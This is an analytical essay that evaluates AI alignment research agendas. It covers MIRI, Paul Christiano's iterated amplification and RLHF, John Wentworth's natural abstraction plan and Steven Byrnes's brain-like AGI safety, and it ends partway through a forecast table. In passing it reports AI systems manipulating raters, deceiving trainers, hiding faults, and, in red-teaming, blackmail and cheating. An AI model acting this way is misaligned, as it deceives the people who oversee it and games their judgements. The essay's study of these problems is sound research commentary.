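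In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published the belief as a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They predict that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. This prediction is far more falsifiable than anything MIRI published about the 2017 project, since one such system that left people alive would refute it. But nobody can use it to check the premise before a superintelligence is built, when the answer could still help a researcher decide what to work on.

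## Iterated amplification: a bet on the kind of AI that was built

MIRI hoped to replace deep learning with something easier to understand. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to the start of 2021, thought developers might keep scaling deep learning up, and asked how anyone could make the result safe. Developers did keep scaling it up, so if Christiano's method, iterated amplification, has disappointed, its supporters can't blame that on developers building a different kind of AI from the one he planned for.

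### Planning for AI with no new ideas in it

In November 2016, Christiano published the case for prosaic alignment, meaning research on how to align such a scaled-up system. He put the chance that people would build prosaic AGI at only "more than 10%", but argued that aligning it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

One reason was that researchers could start immediately. They didn't know which network designs or training tricks would win, but the alignment proposals of the time hardly depended on those details. Christiano also argued that waiting to find out would make each hour of work at most 1/p times as valuable, where p is the probability of the most likely possibility. For example, if the most likely design has a 25% chance of winning, work on it today has a one in four chance of being aimed at the right design. Even if a solution for one design is useless for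 the others, waiting makes each hour of work at most four times as valuable.

Christiano also guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later, because extra work on a problem brings diminishing returns. An early AGI was more likely to be prosaic. If, for illustration, the chance of AGI within 15 years was 20%, early arrival would contribute 0.2 × 10 = 2 units of expected value and late arrival 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so about 71% of the work's expected value would come from the less likely case.

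If AGI turned out not to be prosaic, Christiano still expected it to share many techniques with prosaic systems. If MIRI was right that aligning prosaic AGI was infeasible, he wanted to know as early as possible. He thought MIRI couldn't be confident about this, since the claim that a problem has no solution rules out every solution anyone might think of. But strong evidence that alignment was infeasible would give AI developers a reason to coordinate or change course.

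This is an unusually good ex-ante case because Christiano wrote it down before the outcome, gave a probability, and explained why the work would be worth doing at that probability. Its weakness is that it holds whether or not prosaic AGI arrives, and whether or not anyone can align it, so almost no outcome could count against it. It supports studying the problem but doesn't show that any particular solution will work. Christiano said as much in 2016, when he wrote that the proposals he found most appealing weren't yet developed enough to turn into code.

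### A person with many helpers

Iterated amplification was Christiano's main proposal, and it belongs to the family of ideas that Dewey, with 75% confidence, thought more promising than HRAD. To train a model, developers need some way to tell it how well it is doing. A program can check who won a game of Go, and people can supply the labels for photographs. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, ask what to do when neither a program nor a person can provide this feedback.

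Their example is choosing between two designs for a public transport system. People's snap judgements may be poor, and finding out how a design performs takes ten years. Developers could train the AI to maximise something easy to measure, such as how satisfied passengers say they are, but a capable AI might learn to manipulate passengers into giving high ratings.

The alternative is to give the person helpers. The person splits the question into parts, such as what each design costs, whom it serves badly and what could go wrong. Copies of the AI answer the parts, and the person weighs up their answers. With H for the person and X for the AI, Christiano and colleagues call this team Amplify^H(X). *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses M for the model and Amp(M) for the team, and defines the simplest version of the method as repeatedly training M to imitate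 Amp(M). In the 2018 experiments the cycle had four parts, which ran in parallel:

1. H takes a question and asks a sub-question, and X answers it. They do this a fixed number of times, and then H answers the original question.
2. A second model learns to predict what H does, meaning which sub-questions H asks and how H combines the answers.
3. The second model takes H's place and works with copies of X to answer many more questions.
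4. X learns to give those answers directly, without any helpers.

At first X's answers are useless, so H can answer only the questions that a person can answer alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then use copies of X to help with slightly harder questions, and X learns to copy those answers too. If H always asks three sub-questions and the copying is perfect, X is as good as one person after the first round. H and three copies of X then make a team of four. Once X can imitate that team, H with three copies of the new X is equivalent to 13 people. After three more rounds, the total is 364.

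DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games in a similar way. A search procedure found better moves than the network would have chosen alone, the network learned to imitate the search, and the improved network made the next search better. But the rules of a board game determine who won, whereas nothing outside the amplification loop determines which answers are good. The AI therefore has to learn the goal from the way H combines the parts. This was attractive for safety because there is no separate score for the AI to game.

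The method depends on two assumptions. The first, which Christiano and colleagues call their key assumption, is that a person can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy. The team needn't be efficient, and even a 10% improvement would give X something to learn from. The second is that the copying is faithful. Yudkowsky doubted this, because training a model to imitate something tends to produce a rough match with quirks, and nobody had shown that a huge organisation of such copies would still do what its members were meant to do.

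The applicability condition that came true is different from both of these. Developers did build AI from large neural networks, and those networks even turned out to be good at answering questions in plain language, as H's helpers have to do. Whether people can usefully split up hard questions is a separate matter.

### From puzzles to novels

The 2018 experiments used five small puzzles. In one, the model was given a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to work out where an item ends up after dozens of shuffles. This is easy to split into smaller questions. For 40 shuffles, the first question is where the item is after 20, and the second is where an item in that position goes after 20 more.

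Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with ordinary training on the correct answers. Amplification learned to solve all five puzzles almost as fast, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training had to be supplied with tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split up a question, depending on the puzzle.

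The experiment could have failed, because a model that learns from a team made up largely of its own copies might have drifted into nonsense. It didn't, but the experiment also did not test the key assumption. No people took part, and a hand-written algorithm split puzzles that the researchers already knew how to split. The researchers acknowledge this and write that removing such simplifications will "ultimately test the hypothesis" that amplification is useful for complex real tasks. They therefore identify the decisive experiment, which most agendas don't do, but they give no date for it.

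OpenAI came closest to running iterated amplification in 2021, when it trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). GPT-3 could take in only about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and the training books averaged more than 100,000 words. So a program cut each book into chunks, and the model summarised the chunks, then summarised the summaries until one was left. People rated each step using only the text the model had been given for that step, so they could supervise a summary of a book they hadn't read. Having them read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per data point.

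For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too new to be in the training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's. The best model got 6 out of 7 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 out of 7 on just over 15%. On average, its summaries were much worse than people's, and they often read like lists of events.

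The model's failures are more informative than its average performance. Errors in lower-level summaries accumulated at higher levels. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance, but the model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. Important clues in a mystery may seem too trivial to include in the first round of summaries. Training on more levels of the process didn't help much. A model trained only on the opening chunks and the first step of combining them did about as well as one trained at every level, and the last model the team trained at every level was noticeably worse than the one before it.

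The human feedback worked well, but the part that came from amplification caused problems. This was one task and one generation of models, and because a program split the books mechanically, nobody tested whether a person or a model could have chosen better sub-questions. The result is still mild evidence against the key assumption. Wu and colleagues say that splitting tasks up "could be fundamentally limiting".

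The work was also late. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalls planning a first prototype of amplification with language models for around the end of 2018, and says this schedule was about 2.5 times too optimistic. If he made the plan in mid-2017, the prototype would have taken nearly four years instead of 18 months, which roughly fits the timing of the book project. This missed milestone is weak evidence, because research schedules slip for good ideas as well as bad ones and outsiders learned of it only afterwards.

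### What became of the bet

The forecast about the form of AI did well. Ngo criticises much of what Christiano did with it, but accepts in *What just happened?* that events have vindicated it, because AGI is now much closer and researchers haven't learned anything fundamentally new about intelligence on the way. The forecast was a minority view at the time. In 2019 Jan Leike gave a talk to DeepMind's safety team arguing on similar grounds for AGI in about six years, which proved too short. As Ngo remembers it, almost nobody at the company apart from its co-founder Shane Legg was sympathetic. Christiano's published forecast of "more than 10%" wasn't very bold, though, because a forecaster could defend it after almost any outcome. He also thought that developers would most likely train prosaic AGI by reinforcement learning, whereas they use reinforcement learning on language models only after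 training them to predict text.

Learning from human feedback did even better. In its usual form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the main model is trained to score well on those predictions. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, later admitted he had expected it to fail on language models because it "seemed too easy". RLHF became a standard part of training at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Christiano was right about something many well-informed people doubted, and that kind of success earns an agenda some credit.

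Amplification did not become the main method. Geoffrey Irving had proposed a related method in which AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He, Christiano and Leike had all justified feedback training as a first step towards something better. "To a first approximation, this next thing never came," Ngo writes. He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI whose work people can't easily judge, and neither made much progress. Anthropic instead handed more and more of the checking to AI, first by replacing many human ratings with AI ratings and then by having models write tests and search for each other's faults.

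Supporters could call this amplification under another name, since AI is helping people supervise AI. But amplification had a definite structure, in which a person splits a question into parts and the AI learns to imitate the result. If any AI help counts, almost every laboratory is doing amplification, and the claim can no longer be proved wrong. Ngo thinks that Anthropic now uses AI help too haphazardly to keep track of whether its models are deceiving it, which is nearly the reverse of what Christiano had in mind.

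The wider field of scalable oversight has done better than amplification. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, told Transformer that the basic methods have worked better than he expected, although people have put less effort into developing them than he hoped. Amplification may have fallen behind because of this lack of effort, because splitting up tasks works badly, or because less demanding methods were good enough for the models of the time. Only a problem with splitting up tasks would show that the idea was wrong.

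In a comment under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano grants that most follow-up work to RLHF "didn't work that well for GPT-3" but says it seems to have started working since. Saying that a method needs stronger models is a different excuse from saying that it was a bet on a world that didn't come about. It is also more testable, because developers keep building stronger models.

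### Right about AI, right about the method?

Ngo mainly objects that the engineering diverged from the theory almost immediately. Amplification's supporters spent most of their time on feedback training, and Ngo thinks a far-sighted person who only wanted more capable AI would have done little in those papers differently. He adds that Christiano's case for amplification relied heavily on the safety of imitation, while the feedback papers all added reinforcement learning because it performed better.

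The point about imitation is weaker. In 2018 Christiano and colleagues already suspected that in many important applications they would use the person and helpers to define a reward and then train the AI to maximise it. And the book project did join theory and engineering at least once. But the other point is good. If people who cared about safety and people who didn't would have done the same work, its success is no evidence for the theory of safety that went with it.

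Ngo also says that Christiano was right about prosaic AI, and right that AI would improve more gradually than Yudkowsky expected, but that people wrongly took this as evidence for OpenAI's research directions and its whole strategy. Ngo holds Christiano partly responsible because he joined OpenAI and didn't criticise it in public while he was there.

The inference is bad, whoever was to blame for it. Someone who correctly predicts that a city will build an underground railway hasn't shown that their signalling system will stop the trains from colliding. The forecast doesn't even give a reason to prefer amplification over agent foundations. Christiano had contrasted prosaic alignment with MIRI's hope of understanding intelligence much more deeply. Ngo points out that the two are compatible, because researchers could use a deeper understanding of intelligence to align a system that engineers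 had built without it. That is why he now works on agent foundations.

Christiano's published defence is about the feedback work. He argues in the 2023 retrospective that amplification and debate both depend on learning from expensive human judgements, so nobody could have built them before getting the simple version to work. Building it also shows where it fails, which is more convincing than an argument about where it might. Marks of Anthropic makes a similar point in reply to Ngo. If researchers had skipped feedback training and gone straight to debate, and debate had seemed to work, they couldn't have told whether the success came from the debating or just from the human labels.

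Ngo's essay has no good answer to this argument, which is enough to justify doing the feedback work first. It is harder to say whether the work was worth its side effects. Christiano makes what he calls a wild guess that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT alone did as much to advance AI as about $10 billion of investment, and that most of its success came from feedback training. Christiano answered that people had underestimated language models and would have noticed eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out. The two estimates differ enormously because they rest on different assumptions about what would have happened without ChatGPT, which nobody can check.

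People can check part of this defence, however. Work is valuable as a first step only if something can follow it, and Christiano accepts that if the whole approach is impractical, most of the benefits he claims for the feedback work aren't real. He also thinks the arguments against the approach have specific weaknesses. Almost all of them apply only once AI has passed human level, and they don't make clear how far past it. They make it plausible that models will learn to deceive their trainers despite simple countermeasures, but can't justify a probability of 90% rather than 50%. They also don't show that nobody can fundamentally improve on RLHF. Christiano thus comes close to stating the cruxes of the decision, as Ngo wants people to do, though he attached no dates to them.

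### Work that people can't check

Amplification was meant for questions that people can't judge unaided, but most of the evidence so far comes from models whose work people can still judge. Leike, who now leads Anthropic's alignment science team, told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Greenblatt expects many methods to start failing once they are.

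Developers have broadly two ways to get good behaviour on work that people can't check. They can extend what people are able to check, as amplification tries to do, or they can train a model on cases that people can check and hope that it behaves equally well elsewhere. If the second way were reliable, amplification would be unnecessary, and the bet on it would have lost to an easier method.

Nobody knows yet how reliable it is. In the 2026 exchange with Ngo, Marks points out that AI could have turned out nearly useless for work that a program can't score, such as gathering information or investigating how another AI behaved. AI does help with such work, though Marks thinks it helps much less than with work that a program can score.

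There are also warning signs. Transformer reports that researchers who tried to provoke misaligned behaviour have found blackmail, deception and cheating. It also quotes Dario Amodei, who thinks problems are especially likely once AI becomes more powerful than people, because it will have many more ways to act, including ways to hide what it is doing.

So the easier alternative hasn't yet proved reliable, and the problem Christiano set out to solve remains. That makes amplification, or something like it, more valuable than it would be if training carried over reliably, but no more likely to work. A supporter who cites these warning signs in favour of the method would be confusing the need for a solution with evidence that this one works.

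Ngo has made a forecast that would help settle the matter. He expects most work on scalable oversight to produce useful training data for current models but not to reliably oversee much more capable ones. Researchers could start testing this now with questions that specialists can answer and ordinary raters can't. They could give some raters helpers that work on separate parts of the question, as in amplification, and others the same model as a plain assistant, at the same cost. If amplification works, the first group should judge answers more accurately and keep that lead as the models improve.

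## John Wentworth's plan and its yearly updates

John Wentworth's alignment research depends on a claim about minds in general, so the kind of AI that developers build should matter little to it. Wentworth has also published an update on the work at the end of every year since 2021, which few alignment researchers do.

The claim, called the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that many different minds looking at the same world will settle on roughly the same high-level concepts. Wentworth's usual example is a box of gas. Each collision between molecules increases any uncertainty about their motion, and soon the only information useful for prediction is in the quantities that collisions leave unchanged, such as the total energy. A person, an alien and a superintelligence would therefore all have to describe the gas by its energy, its volume and the number of molecules.

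Wentworth's 2021 post *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* splits the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, a short summary is enough to predict the system's effects on things far away. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought, and the third is that many other kinds of mind learn them too. The hypothesis is hard to refute with a single counterexample because, in a summary hosted by the Topos Institute, it covers only "most human concepts" and "a wide range" of minds.

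### A concept that anyone can translate

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a formal version. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about what they observe but may explain it with completely different internal variables. Suppose they are looking at two small patches, X₁ and X₂, of a picture of a bicycle. Alice explains the patches with a variable Λ, such as the bicycle's colour. Her variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

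Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation means that once you know Λ, seeing one patch doesn't help you predict the other. Redundancy means that you can work out Λ from either patch alone. If the factory paints each bicycle red or blue at random, and specks of dirt land on the patches independently, colour meets both conditions.

Suppose that Bob has no word for colour and explains the patches with some other variable that also mediates between them. His variable must still determine whether the bicycle is red or blue. If it left both possible, looking at the first patch would reveal the colour of the second, so his variable would not mediate between them. Alice therefore knows that her concept is a function of Bob's, without knowing anything else about how he thinks. Wentworth and Lorell prove this in general. They also prove the converse,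 that Alice can have this guarantee only if her concept is a natural latent.

Their results allow for small errors, which matters because the interesting cases are usually approximate. For example, if you flip a biased coin 1,000 times, the side that comes up more often will nearly always do so again in the next 1,000 flips, unless the coin is close to fair.

Some systems have no natural latent. Suppose two towns have the same weather, rain or sun, on 90% of days, and all four combinations of weather occur. Then anything you could determine with certainty from either town alone would have to be a constant, and a constant can't explain why the towns usually agree.

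The theorem also doesn't show that Bob thinks in terms of colour. His variable can be the entire first patch, pixel by pixel. That determines the colour, as the theorem requires, but he may never have separated colour from everything else in the patch. Only experiments can show whether neural networks divide up the world as people do.

### Why it would help, and when it wouldn't be needed

People care about trees and other people, not arrangements of atoms, so an AI that serves human values has to be aimed at high-level things. If the hypothesis is true, a capable AI will already have concepts close to ours. Researchers who knew what form those concepts take could look for a suitable one inside the network and make it the AI's goal. Wentworth calls this last step retargeting the search. It assumes that the AI plans by searching for ways to reach a goal and someone can swap the goal without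 rebuilding everything else. Several commenters doubt this, because a mind's values may be spread through all its habits and ways of thinking.

The hypothesis could also be true and make Wentworth's work unnecessary. If networks learn human concepts anyway, developers might align them just by rewarding good behaviour and fixing problems as they appear. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth gives this "alignment by default" a roughly 10% chance. He expects the natural abstraction part to hold, but thinks a network trained on human ratings will learn to predict the raters' mistakes as well as their values. So the agenda is most useful if concepts converge and ordinary training still fails, while evidence of convergence alone also supports relying on ordinary training.

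Wentworth argued in 2021 that a general understanding of agents would apply to whatever machine learning produced, even if it looked very different from GPT-3. If the agenda fails, he will therefore have trouble blaming the failure on AI developing differently than he expected. He could still say that powerful AI came too soon, but that excuse depends on his forecasts of how long the work would take.

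### What Wentworth forecast

*The Plan*, from December 2021, has two main steps: clear up the basic confusions about agents, then build an AI that learns human values and pursues them. Wentworth gave this a better than even chance of working in time. He knew MIRI's work on agent foundations had gone slowly, but thought MIRI had asked the wrong questions. Its researchers wanted to design an AI with provable guarantees, while he wanted to understand agents of every kind, including bacteria and markets. He could therefore check his ideas against agents that already exist.

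The table compares the main forecasts in that post and its successors with what Wentworth later reported. The successors are *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), the 2023 version, an update at the end of 2024, and *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025).

| Made in December | Forecast | Date and probability | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Efficient algorithms for finding abstractions in simulated worlds | First half of 2022; no probability | 2022: "basically didn't happen" |
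| 2021 | Alignment research acquires a shared roadmap and tools, or Wentworth at least has workable ones | About five years; no probability | 2022: somewhat ahead of schedule. 2024: hope for the field largely gone |
| 2021 | The whole plan works in time | Better than 50%, with AGI most likely 10–15 years away | 2022: slightly more optimistic. 2024: definitely below 50% |
| 2022 | The field converges on decoding the internal language of neural networks | One to two years; 40% | 2024: hope of a shared paradigm largely gone |
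| 2022 | The plan needs about seven more years | Around 2029; no probability | 2024: the work would have to go three to four times faster to be on track |
| 2023 | If the theory works on an image generator, it probably becomes a simple product | No date or probability | 2024: it did not work very well |
| 2024 | If the excitement about reasoning models is overblown, AGI is about ten years away and an AI winter is likely soon; if not, AI that can improve itself is two to three years away | Winter within "the next year or so"; overblown judged more likely than not | 2025: no new estimate |
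| 2025 | None with a date; the aim is to find the next "foothold" | None | |

Wentworth's failure to deliver the algorithms is the clearest miss, because he had named a product and a deadline. He said he had spent much of the year on conferences and on training new researchers. That may be true, but it doesn't explain the mixed results of the experiments he did run. He and a colleague tried and failed to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A test on a small image network went better.

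Even so, Wentworth began the 2022 update by saying that the plan was going "pretty well". He had privately estimated the year before that the whole plan would take about eight years, and his gut feeling was that he was on schedule or slightly ahead. Readers could check the algorithms, but they had never seen the eight-year estimate.

The plan is at least specific enough to check later. Wentworth had expected to need about three of the eight years for the core concepts and the other five to make them work in practice, with some overlap. The first three years ended in December 2024. A year later, he and David Lorell described natural latents as a "first core mathematical piece" and the search for the next one as wide open, which puts the work behind that schedule.

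The 40% forecast, by contrast, is a poor test of Wentworth's judgement, because a single miss is weak evidence against a probability that low. He deserves credit for giving a number and later admitting that he had lost hope.

### New targets, same research

In 2022, Wentworth stopped aiming specifically for an AI that learns human values and set out to find which of several targets an AI could most naturally represent. One was corrigibility, meaning roughly that an AI lets people correct it. He had doubted that corrigibility was a coherent concept but came to think it might be. The change gave the plan more ways to succeed without adding a prediction that could fail, and Wentworth wrote that it hadn't changed his daily work.

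Wentworth looks for "robust bottlenecks", problems that block many different routes to aligned AI, so that his work will still make sense after surprises. An engineer trying to invent the transistor in 1940, for example, could have built better tools for measuring electric fields without knowing which design would win. This is a good policy under uncertainty, and it amounts to a defence of the research written in advance. But it also means that a change of target can't show that the research was misdirected. Aligning a very capable AI without understanding abstraction would refute the claim that abstraction blocks most of the routes, but nobody can run that test yet.

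The 2023 change of method was riskier. Wentworth and Lorell replaced their earlier mathematics with natural latents, which don't require infinitely large systems and handle approximation better. They then tried to build an editor that would let users change the variables in an image generator that correspond to natural latents. If the theory was right, these variables should match human concepts better than those in earlier tools, so users could do things like move one person's head. After three to four months, the editor still didn't work very well.

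The revised theory made a new prediction that could turn out false, as Lakatos required. The prediction failed, but Wentworth and Lorell learned little from this because they had deliberately tried the easiest and crudest option at every step and couldn't tell whether the theory or the shortcuts were at fault. They came to regard the project as a major mistake. Several weeks of applying the theory to fluids also produced nothing notable.

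Wentworth has something like a stopping rule, but for changing strategy rather than giving up. Since 2021 he has written that once AGI was about 18 to 24 months away, he would shift to putting together the best solution he could from what he understood. At the end of 2024 he thought the excitement about reasoning models was probably overblown, in which case an AI winter was likely soon. No winter came in 2025 or 2026, which is evidence for his other scenario, in which AI can improve itself by the end of 2027 at the latest. Under that scenario, he would have changed strategy around the end of 2025 if he had followed his rule. In his 2025 update he gave no new timeline and planned to stay with foundational work "until very late in the game". He may have had good reasons to think there was more time, but readers can't tell whether he had dropped the rule or just changed his estimate.

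### Did the hypothesis predict what researchers found?

The best evidence for convergence has come mostly from other people. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the possible meanings already. Researchers have found many human-readable concepts inside neural networks, and can sometimes join parts of different networks into one that works. Wentworth and Lorell also cite 2024 work by Minyoung Huh and colleagues suggesting that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations.

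Wentworth publicly predicted convergence in 2021, so he didn't make up the hypothesis to fit the 2024 result. At one point he put about 70% on both the hypothesis and the claim that the things people value are natural abstractions being true, and he later raised this to at least 85%. But the prediction was not very daring by 2021. He recalls that most people in the mid-2010s expected networks to be an inscrutable mess, while the researcher Chris Olah expected the opposite and found a lot of interpretable structure. Wentworth also didn't say how similar two networks would have to be. A reviewer of the 2021 post asked what would count as success or failure in the planned tests, and the post has no clear answer.

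*Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 critique by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, separates the hypothesis that many minds learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical account of those abstractions, which is based on redundant information. It also gives formal proofs of several of his theorems, while criticising the agenda's progress, methods and relevance to alignment. The distinction is useful because similarities between networks are evidence for the general hypothesis, but don't show that the shared concepts satisfy mediation and redundancy. When Wentworth and Lorell tried to use natural latents in a real network, the results were poor.

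Supporters can easily blur this difference. A survey of the field, under the heading *Natural abstractions*, lists the paper by Huh and colleagues among the agenda's outputs, but names none of the paper's four authors among the people working on the agenda. The agenda predicted the broad direction of the finding, but counting the paper as the agenda's own work credits it with a result that others produced.

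There is also evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis. One critic notes that nobody in 1600 had a correct formal concept of pressure, temperature or entropy, although these are some of the most natural concepts in physics. People had lived with hot and cold things for perhaps 200,000 years by then. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns what someone could work out from another mind's variables. But it suggests that a mind can go without a natural concept for a very long time, which matters because someone looking for a particular concept inside an AI can find it only if the AI has it.

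Another commenter suspects that the world seems simple partly because we write textbooks only about the cases that divide into a few interacting parts. Nobody draws a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C, for example, because it would need far too many arrows. A more capable mind might find such cases just as easy to handle, using concepts that we lack.

### Gliders and the Moon

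Many alignment researchers object more generally to this kind of work because people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. A critic of Wentworth argues that for every mathematical model that captures what matters in a complicated system, a great many similar-looking ones don't, and that people can tell them apart only by experiment. Physicists can pursue grand theories because they can usually test them. When they can't, as with string theory, they argue for decades about whether to keep funding the work.

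Wentworth replies that feedback is useful only if you are measuring the right thing. A company can test many versions of its website and still lose money if it tracks the wrong numbers. Nobody will reach the Moon by building gliders that fly a little further each time. He thinks researchers don't yet understand alignment well enough to know whether a change is progress. More attempts may not help, because people who overlooked a problem in the first ten versions will probably overlook it in the next ten. Training on human ratings could make this worse by rewarding a model for hiding its faults.

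He is right about this, and anyone who judges alignment by how well a chatbot behaves in tests should worry about it. But his argument is against a particular kind of feedback and doesn't explain how a theorist would discover a mistake. Wentworth does use experiments. If engineers in 1600 had wanted a tower a mile high, he argues, they should have tested materials and beams instead of building taller and taller towers. He and Lorell talk through how their mathematics applies to simple cases, such as a simulated rigid object, and then program small tests. He also worries that findings about today's networks won't apply to future ones, which is one reason to study physical systems as well.

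The disagreement is then about whether these smaller tests are demanding enough, and so far they haven't given the theory much support. Even the early success with an image network was modest. The network was small, and Wentworth later explained that he had only been trying to move anything in the picture in a natural way. He set a higher standard for the editor, and doing about as well as before didn't meet it. As he says, a theory can be correct long before anyone gets it to work, but a wrong theory would also fail to work in its early years.

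In 2022 Wentworth said that theory had gone faster than he expected and practice slower. He called this a potential "red flag" for a theory losing touch with reality, though he thought the gap was still too small to worry about. When a commenter reminded him of this two years later, after the image editor had failed, he answered that the practical side had since gone about as he expected. He had never said how large a gap would worry him.

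### What a yearly account can show

Wentworth's accounts are still far more useful to an outsider than anything MIRI published about its secret research. They show that he missed a deadline, changed his target and became less optimistic, and they let readers compare his explanations with what he had written before. He volunteered most of the bad news, including the failures in the Game of Life and the months lost on the editor.

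But Wentworth chooses which forecasts to revisit, and he often measures progress by his own sense of it. He also publishes less about the research itself than his regular updates suggest. In the published conversation *Trying to understand John Wentworth’s research agenda*, someone assessing his application to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, tells him he hasn't written much about his current main research direction.

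Critics of the 2025 update disagreed with Wentworth about how much natural latents have achieved. One thought that Wentworth and Lorell had jumped from a few examples to a general theory, when they should have studied many particular concepts first. Another thought they understood some extremely simple cases a bit better and mistook this for being close to a definitive theory of concepts. A list of dated milestones would show whether the work was speeding up or slowing down, though it would not settle that disagreement.

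In 2021, Wentworth made a five-year forecast that ends in December 2026. He expected that by about then he would at least have a workable paradigm of his own. One example of what it might make possible was a tool that could extract a trained network's natural abstractions and measure whether the network has learned what a tree is.

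## Steven Byrnes's brain-like AGI safety: a bet on AI not yet built

Unlike Wentworth's theory, which is meant to apply to any mind, Steven Byrnes's research applies only if developers build a particular kind. Byrnes, whose work the Astera Institute has funded since 2022, studies how to make AI safe if it learns and makes decisions in roughly the way a human brain does. Nobody has built AI like that yet. Language models may make it irrelevant, or their progress may stall and developers may turn to brain-like AI, so nobody can yet say whether the agenda will apply.

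### A learner and its drives

Byrnes set out the agenda in a fifteen-part series, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He divides the brain into two parts. The larger part, which includes the cortex, starts out knowing nothing about the world, like a neural network with random settings, and learns from experience. The smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives. It signals that pain is bad and that eating when hungry is good, and the larger part learns how to get more of the good signals.

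Machine-learning researchers would call this a form of model-based reinforcement learning. The learner builds a model of its surroundings, uses it to predict the results of different actions, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The reward function is the rule that determines the reward. Byrnes argues that all human desires ultimately come from the brain's reward function, even the desire for justice. He thinks innate drives produce both the hunger of people on hunger strike and their longing for freedom, though they may feel that the hunger is an intrusion and the longing is their true self.

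One of his arguments is that MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board and video games, would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice if its reward were always zero. That shows that a learner needs some reward, but not that the reward must be social, since a child might learn to be kind because kindness brings food and comfort. The evidence from rodents is more relevant, because researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that control aggression and others that control parenting.

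The safety problem is that anyone who builds such an AI has to write its reward function. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, Byrnes expects developers to try obvious reward functions, switch the system off when it misbehaves, fix the problem and try again. He thinks this works while the AI is weak, but once it is capable enough, one bad reward function could produce an AI that doesn't care whether people live or die, and the developers might not get another try.

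People have brains like this, and some people turn out wise and kind. Byrnes has therefore spent years on what the 2024 edition of *My AGI safety research* calls "reverse-engineering human social instincts". He published a sketch of how they might work in late 2024, and in 2025 he proposed two drives. One rewards sympathy and underlies compassion. The other rewards approval, and he uses it to explain why people enforce norms and why they chase status.

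### Guessing at flight in 1870

The first post of the series, *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, compares choosing an agenda to guessing in 1870 what a flying machine would look like. "Like a bird", "like an airship" and "like neither" would all have been reasonable guesses, and the Wright brothers borrowed from both birds and airships and added ideas of their own. Byrnes likewise sorts future AGI into brain-like, prosaic and other, and wants people to prepare for all three. He says that anyone who accepts this portfolio argument hardly needs to know how likely each type is.

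Byrnes nevertheless gives a ">>50% probability that we'll have a sufficiently-brain-like AGI" for the series to be very relevant. The wording comes from the July 2024 revision, whose list of changes since 2022 doesn't mention the figure. Byrnes already knew the obvious objection in March 2022, when *“Intro to brain-like-AGI safety” series halfway point* included, among the questions a reader might ask, why anyone should study this when there was "no particular reason to expect" AGI to be brain-like.

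Byrnes gave three reasons for starting decades early. Early findings could steer developers towards a safer kind of AGI, nobody knows how long the safety research will take, and people may take decades to accept even a correct argument that some design is dangerous. He conceded that if prosaic AGI was, say, five years away, "we almost certainly don't need to think about brain-like AGI", but he was very doubtful that it was that close.

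So in 2022 Byrnes justified the agenda by arguing that prosaic AGI probably wouldn't arrive soon, not that the work would pay off whatever arrived first. He expected some of the work to carry over to other systems. *“Intro to brain-like-AGI safety” series just finished*, from May 2022, already notes that brain-like AGI would share its safety-relevant features with a known family of model-based reinforcement learners, so he didn't invent this wider use later to rescue the agenda. But he saw hardly any overlap with the safety of language models.

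The ">>50%" estimate is a problem because it has no date. Suppose there is an 80% chance that somebody eventually builds brain-like AGI, but only a 30% chance that this happens before some other AI has transformed the world. If that other AI kills everyone or takes over safety research, Byrnes's work matters only in the 30% of cases where brain-like AGI comes first, so 80% is the wrong number to use when deciding whether to fund it.

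### What language models weren't supposed to do

In April 2023, shortly after GPT-4 came out, Byrnes published *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*. He put "pretty low weight" on large language models (LLMs) becoming AI that transforms the world, mainly for theoretical reasons that he kept mostly to himself in case they helped someone build such AI. He told a commenter that his forecasting record was "basically nonexistent". The table lists his main claims since then.

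| Made in | Claim | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | No transformative AI in 2023, and probably none in 2024 | Correct, but a safe forecast |
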